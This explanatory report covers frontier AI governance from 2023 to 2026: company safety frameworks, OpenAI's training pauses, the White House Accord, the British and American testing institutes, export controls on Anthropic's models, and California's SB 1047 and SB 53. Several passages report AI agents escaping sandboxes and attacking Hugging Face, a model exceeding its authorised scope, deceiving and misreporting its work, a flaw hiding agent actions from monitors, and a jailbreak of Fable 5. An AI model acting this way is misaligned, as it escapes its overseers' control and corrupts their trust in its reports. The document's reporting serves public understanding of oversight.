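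Some promises to delay survive in an appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
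| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover the situation people worry about most, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. The policy contains no promise to delay in that case.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. Suppose a careful company adds 1 point of risk a year and a careless one adds 4. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 5 to 4. But if its customers and engineers then move to the careless company, which speeds up and adds 5.5, the pause has increased the total risk. The argument is sound if this shift happens, but it is hard to know how often or how quickly it would. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

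Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the post announcing the change. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish after the next model is out. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results don't persuade anyone, especially in a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has said that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

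Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some conclude that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything, and ask why another company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Anthropic employees disputed that it had. They told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and pointed to it as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

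Anthropic can fairly say that it made the change openly. It could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Still, a promise is of little use to those who relied on it if its maker withdraws it when keeping it begins to look like a disadvantage. The competition was also foreseeable in 2023. I think the more defensible criticism is that Anthropic should have stated the condition about rivals from the start.

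Some of version 3 is stricter than earlier versions. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and show staff the full text. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside firm will check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. These changes make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but in ordinary cases the chief executive and one senior employee still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Version 3.1 adds a statement that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, but it was already free to do so.

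Those same two people must propose any further change to the policy, and the board must approve it. The trust must be consulted, but it can't block the change.

OpenAI had added a similar escape clause earlier, when it updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. METR found that Google DeepMind's framework has conditions for halting both release and development, but SaferAI marked it down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall at all of them.

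### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI held back work several times in two months in 2026, although these documents alone would have given little reason to expect such restraint. Much of that work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

| What OpenAI held back | What came first | Published rule behind it | What happened next |
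|---|---|---|---|
| Astra work below the new security standard, from early August | Tests of Astra's cyber ability, weeks after the Hugging Face attack | The Critical threshold | Some had resumed by 18 August, but much was still on hold |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, then the Astra result | The Critical threshold, in part | The pause had ended by 18 August |
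| The largest planned RL run | The same two events | The Critical threshold, in part | It was still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models, from September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | None that OpenAI cited | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | An internal standard for release | OpenAI gave no new date |

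The written threshold had the most influence in the first case. It existed before the model did, it required OpenAI to protect a Critical model during development, and the company acted on an uncertain result. Even in that case, the threshold's influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, because by August everyone at OpenAI knew what an agent with hacking skills could do from inside a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for the wider slowdown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's view that the changes were not solely a response to the attack.

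The two-week pause seems to have gone further than the framework required. It covered the latest models meant for release, and OpenAI had already suspended some internal use of its models immediately after the attack, before reaching any conclusion about Astra. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and tests in which models used tools. It now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The Superalignment team could never get the 20% it was promised, though that was a share of a different total. The incident seems to have done more than that pledge to get computing power devoted to safety. OpenAI also concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it began rewriting the document.

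OpenAI paused training in September because of another escape, apparently without any published threshold triggering the pause. It used the time to have teams of its own agents try to break out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training, but outsiders have less reason to be sure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but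 they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will give up something commercially valuable because of a test. The model was due to go into ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope, showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported what it had done. These faults don't fit neatly under the Preparedness Framework, whose main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders don't know exactly what that bar is or whether it will be the same next year. OpenAI was also under intense outside attention when it announced the decision,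 eight days after the September escape and one day before its president went to the White House to sign a safety agreement.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. It had recently found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, so an incident is again the most likely cause. The February policy did not require a pause in such a case.

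These episodes weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped important work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and says the security overhaul brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But the two pauses with known dates lasted only 25 days in total. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise was about pauses long enough for a rival to take the lead, and no company has yet tried a pause that long.

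OpenAI later described the August pause as acting on its commitment to respond "appropriately", including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Outsiders could not have used that wording to predict either pause, or as grounds for complaint if neither had happened.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

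The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into systems. An internal team will make sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether they do. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

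SaferAI found that most frameworks lacked audit and independent oversight, so the Accord covers roughly the right things. Companies that already had them need to change the least. OpenAI and Anthropic both had board safety committees before they signed. Google, Meta and xAI have more to do, if their SaferAI governance scores of 12 to 16% reflect their practice.

But the Accord contains no thresholds and no promise to stop anything. A company could build all four layers, receive alarming reports from all of them, and still release the model once its board decided that it had dealt with the problem. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. If the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues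 carry over to AI, joint promises like this are the most likely to reduce demand for a law.

Since then, most of the activity has been scheduling. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, apparently on 3 December, and the White House then announced several dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. The minimum standards for those controls, which the auditors would audit against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

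## How did governments build testing institutes without legal powers?

The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. In 2023 Britain and the United States had taken a more ambitious approach, setting up public institutes to test frontier models themselves. Neither government waited for a law requiring developers to hand over their models, so the institutes could start testing within months but had to rely on the developers' goodwill.

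### Britain buys expertise

Britain's AI Security Institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and almost no staff. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, needed people who understood how developers train large models, but hardly any worked in government. The taskforce recruited from companies and universities, offering salaries well above usual civil-service rates. The institute's listed leaders include Jade Leung, who ran the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

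Access to the models was harder to get than staff. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access. In November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments and developers backed a plan for governments to test models before release, but the plan did not specify which models a company should hand over, how early, or what would happen if a test went badly.

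The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know which tests the British institute would run and how long they would take. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. A company might reasonably fear a leak, or a delay of several weeks while a rival launched, and the institute could not order it to accept either risk. Access later improved. Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute before releasing it in June 2024, and later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

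The institute survived the change of government in July 2024 but lost its original name and some of its work. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government still insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to Jennings-Trace, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. That was roughly true of testing whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not of research on social harms.

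The new name probably helped in Washington, because a few days earlier the US vice-president, JD Vance, had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Along with the name, the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it was courting a company whose models its institute tests.

Money has since become less of a problem. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly $80 million a year. In October 2026, after the summer's security incidents, the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its leadership is less settled. In June it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security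 Institute* (2026) records that Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI taskforce in September.

The extra money doesn't change the institute's legal position. Rost described the institute as resting on a ministerial decision, with no power to block a release. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

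### The American institute shrinks

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. President Biden's administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and doesn't regulate companies. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

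On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement for developers to submit safety test results to the government. The institute's agreements with the companies could continue because they were voluntary. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gave American developers no reason to object.

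CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) says that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November. The centre also now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump has told the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

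| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million, before the extra £120 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press |
| Head | Interim director as of June 2026 | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Legal power to block a release | None | None |
| Public test results | Still appearing in September 2026 | Stopped by August 2026 |

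The lack of publications is more worrying than the empty office. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, since the centre could gain funds and still lose independence.

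### What a company gets from a tester it could refuse

A developer that shows an unreleased model to a government gives up some secrecy and risks a delay, so it wants something in return. Governments can offer testing informed by secret intelligence. A private evaluator can hire excellent biologists, but it can't show them intelligence reports about which groups are seeking a weapon or how foreign hackers work. A tester with access to these reports can warn a developer of dangers in its model that its own staff had no means of recognising.

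Companies also value the credibility that testing gives them. To reassure its customers in June 2026, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has proposed an industry-funded standards body for the United States, expects developers to want their models tested because it shows that they matter. TechCentral quotes him calling this "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money, which suggests that it doesn't fear the body, although it may also prefer a federal tester to regulators in several states.

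The size of these benefits limits how much bad news a voluntary tester can publish. Suppose private testing saves a developer £3 million on average by finding flaws before customers do, while a damaging public report would cost it £5 million in sales. The developer gains by cooperating as long as the chance of such a report is below 60%. If the tester becomes more skilled and the private benefit rises to £4 million, the limit rises to 80%. A good tester can therefore publish more criticism than a mediocre one before developers stop cooperating. Refusing a test is also embarrassing, especially if every rival has agreed, so the tester can publish somewhat more than these figures imply.

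AISI did publish unwelcome results in 2026. The Next Web reported in September that AISI's testers had found Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, more likely than an earlier model to carry out simulated cyberattacks that nobody had requested. AISI named the model, so readers could tell that the result was about OpenAI.

But this was not a very demanding test of the institute's independence. Astra was already on its way to customers when the findings appeared. The testers had also switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, so the results didn't show that the released product was unsafe. OpenAI had by then put Astra in its own highest category of cyber risk, and the findings gave it no reason to reconsider. Other AISI findings from 2026, such as how quickly models are getting better at hacking, concern the whole industry rather than any one developer. A result published before launch that contradicted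 the developer's own account of its model would be much better evidence of independence. Such results are hard to find, and outsiders can't know what the institute decided not to publish.

Because CAISI stays silent, the public hears its opinions from the companies it assesses. Anthropic announced CAISI's favourable opinion of its safeguards and had an incentive to quote the most flattering part. Outsiders can't check whether CAISI attached conditions to that opinion.

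### Washington asks for a first look

In June 2026 the US government began to influence model releases directly without a new statute, starting with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. He had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the proposed period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

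The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the review. They were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart of GCHQ, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can select together.

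The order gives CAISI's parent body only a consulting role. Austin and Barsky (2026) conclude that it moves the NSA and the Treasury into the central oversight roles, which they call a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. The NSA has far more money and hacking expertise than CAISI, but it is also far more secretive, so the public may learn even less from its tests.

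The review is also narrow, because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". The model in the first section's example, which could help a beginner make a biological weapon, would fall outside the order unless it was also very good at hacking. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Officials therefore can't use the order as a licensing law, but they keep the powers they already have under other laws, as Anthropic discovered ten days later.

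### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block requests for dangerous hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

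On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order applied even to people living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The department used export controls, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

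Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the company had repeated Amazon's work using other models. According to that report, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If that is correct, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but its claim is specific enough that the government could refute it if CAISI still published.

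The company nevertheless trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, which Lutnick described as "certain trusted partners" in a letter seen by Bloomberg and quoted by Fortune (2026). The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and customers had access again the next day.

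Anthropic also made four promises to the government.

- It will give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It will warn them quickly when someone finds a serious way around those safeguards.
- It will supply staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and joint research.
- It will work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

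The third promise illustrates the dependence problem. Government testers will get more done with Anthropic's chips, but they will then need computing power, as well as models, from a company they test. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic had its own reason to end the standoff, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

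The ban on foreign nationals made no obvious exception for AISI's testers, so an American order could cut off the British institute even if a developer wanted to cooperate. AISI may now need the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies. In October the British government said that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

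### OpenAI agrees to wait

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

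OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that the model was below its "Critical" cyber threshold, so its safety framework didn't require the delay. CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

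The wider launch came on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had approved it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official denying this: "No such permission is required or granted". Legally, the official was right, since the June order created no duty to ask. But OpenAI held back its best model until the meetings and tests were over, which suggests that it treated approval as necessary in practice.

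### Real power, used without rules

Supporters of government oversight can point to quick results. The government got Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market within hours, and obtained a new safeguard and several lasting promises from the company. Two weeks later, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, agreed to a delay after only a request. OpenAI had presumably noticed what happened to Anthropic, which, according to Politico, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. CAISI and AISI had spent more than two years asking for access, and neither had ever delayed a launch so visibly.

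CAISI played a small part in this. It tested the models and helped the companies show that they had dealt with the government's worries, but the threat of Commerce Department export controls made them cooperate. A voluntary tester may do much better when another part of government can punish companies that refuse. But its staff may find it harder to give an honest opinion, because a bad result could lead to a ban they think excessive.

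Critics object that nobody knew the rules. The government published no criteria for restricting a model and offered no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration, says the informal system has "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". The White House makes this worse by denying that companies need its permission, because a company then has no official refusal to appeal against.

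Anthropic's history with the administration adds to the suspicion. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon later labelled it a supply-chain risk. Some observers saw the export controls as further punishment. The timing fits that explanation, but Amazon's report could also explain the controls, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things, stayed on sale. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government now had a tool it could use "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient".

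Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. His point has some force, since Anthropic had said that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a statute to set out a process for doing so that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

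The arbitrariness matters for safety as well as fairness. A developer can prepare for a published threshold by testing early and fixing what it finds. If it thinks officials act on politics or a newspaper story, it has more reason to spend money on lobbyists and less reason to tell the government about a flaw. After Amazon's researchers did useful work, a rival's product was unavailable for 18 days, so the next company that finds a flaw in its own model may question whether to report it.

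Export controls are also poorly suited to many of the dangers. They restrict what foreigners can use, so a developer that could reliably check nationality might have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. They do little to stop an American criminal from misusing a model, and nothing to stop a model from misbehaving on its developer's computers. In July, the month GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Reviews before public release are not designed to prevent such attacks.

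### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the White House seemed to have changed direction again. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the government scrutiny of June with the "self-policing" that Trump endorsed in September. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

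The Force has no power of its own to test or stop a model. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups it will consult, including AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter also requires it to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

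That phrase suggests that officials may again stretch older powers to fit AI, as they did in June. The choice of leaders may not reassure Anthropic either, since Michael has publicly attacked the company and its executives, and none of the four runs CAISI or its parent department. But Clayton has said the report will recommend what role the federal government should play, so it could still propose a more orderly approach. Developers would learn most from a report that named the official who can restrict a model, the test results that would justify a restriction, and the body that would hear an appeal.

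## How did binding laws and regulators come about?

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 using export controls that Congress had written with other technologies in mind. Rules written for AI took longer, because legislators had to get them past a governor, a president or, in Europe, most of 27 national governments. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws aimed at frontier developers, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable. The EU had an office that could fine these developers, and Australia's government had promised a regulator.

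### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature made the first serious American attempt at a binding law in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered only the largest and most expensive models. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling mass casualties or comparable damage, and required annual outside audits. Companies would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reports that the bill also imposed a form of liability on developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill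 SB 1047*).

Under SB 1047, executives who got the biological-weapon result described in the first section two weeks before launch would have had to consider whether a judge might later find the risk unreasonable. The safety staff would have had a legal argument as well as a scientific one, and the executives could not have settled the dispute just by outranking them.

OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, who runs a frontier AI developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he accepted that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and even that a California-only law might be justified. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued,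 so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also impose strict rules on large models even when they were used for trivial tasks.

That objection can't fully explain the veto, because the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only the largest models. He opened the argument in his veto message with a different fact, that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He also cited the US AI Safety Institute as a source of evidence-based guidance on security risks. The federal government soon renamed the institute and narrowed its remit, so waiting for federal action turned out to be a poor alternative to state law.

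### What came back as SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since become one of Anthropic's trustees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June 2025.

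Newsom had asked for evidence-based policy, and the report took a broad view of what counts as evidence. It argued that policymakers dealing with a new technology should use modelling, simulations and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened, because otherwise they could never act on a danger before it hurt someone. The report recommended making companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers, having outsiders assess risks, and setting up a system for reporting incidents. It neither endorsed nor opposed any particular bill, which probably helped, because legislators could cite it without appearing to side with either camp from 2024.

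Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed the report on most of these points. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision of SB 1047 | What SB 53 did with it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety rules | Kept; large developers must publish and follow them | New York and Illinois have the same duty |
| Incident reports | Kept, with a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours | California is considering a wider definition of an incident |
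| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept | In force |
| A public computing cluster for researchers | Kept, if the legislature funds it | A plan is due by January 2027 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Dropped | No state has one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Under study in California |
| Yearly outside audits | Dropped | Voluntary in California, compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
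| New liability for harm | Dropped | In California, having had an audit can count in a lawsuit |
| Board of Frontier Models | Dropped | New York has created an oversight office |

SB 53 lost its audit requirement late in the legislative process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have had access to anything reasonably necessary, and the attorney general would have received the results. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outsiders, so it omits a tool that the governor's own experts had recommended.

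### How SB 53 works

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled people. Now California's attorney general can sue such a company just for failing to follow its framework.

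However, the company writes the framework and can change it. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. A developer could lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its own policy in February 2026. A framework is also hard to enforce when, like OpenAI's, it leaves executives to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million earns that much in about 17 hours, and one with $50 billion earns it in about ten minutes. The fine won't deter a large developer from a profitable launch. A lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent, since it could bring internal records into court, and a false statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation.

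SB 53's weakest part may be its definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. Reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

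Newsom returned to several of the missing provisions on 18 September 2026. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and agents that had defeated their companies' security measures. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked officials to recommend by 16 November how the state could require outside evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks on safety frameworks, and reports of loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hacks. He also asked about an emergency shut-off, or "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that SB 1047 would have required something similar.

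The order itself imposed none of these things on companies. Any new duty would need a bill, and Newsom had suggested a special session of the legislature to consider the recommendations.

### Who changed position

Newsom's change of position is the easiest to document, because he asked for advice on measures he had refused to sign two years before. Anthropic's position also changed. It had reservations about SB 1047 and sought changes to it, then endorsed SB 53, though it said it would have preferred a federal law. In 2024 it wanted outside testing to develop gradually. According to the Assembly committee, by June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was calling for mandatory tests and a regulator that could block unsafe models, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft.

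OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later supported Illinois's audit law and both of California's 2026 laws on auditors. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would still prefer Congress to require technical assessments nationally, but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

The companies may have changed their minds because the dangers became more obvious. They also have commercial reasons. A developer facing different rules in several states may want one national rule, even if it is stricter than the average state's. And a company that already pays outsiders to examine it loses little when the law makes its rivals do the same. Any of these motives could lead a company to endorse regulation, so an endorsement is little evidence of which one it has. Support for a rule that stopped one of the company's own launches would be better evidence.

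The trade associations changed their positions less. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the SB 1047 veto, and the Business Software Alliance opposed the auditor laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Alliance warned that California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. A member company can therefore support a bill in public while an association it helps to fund opposes it.

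### Creating auditors before requiring audits

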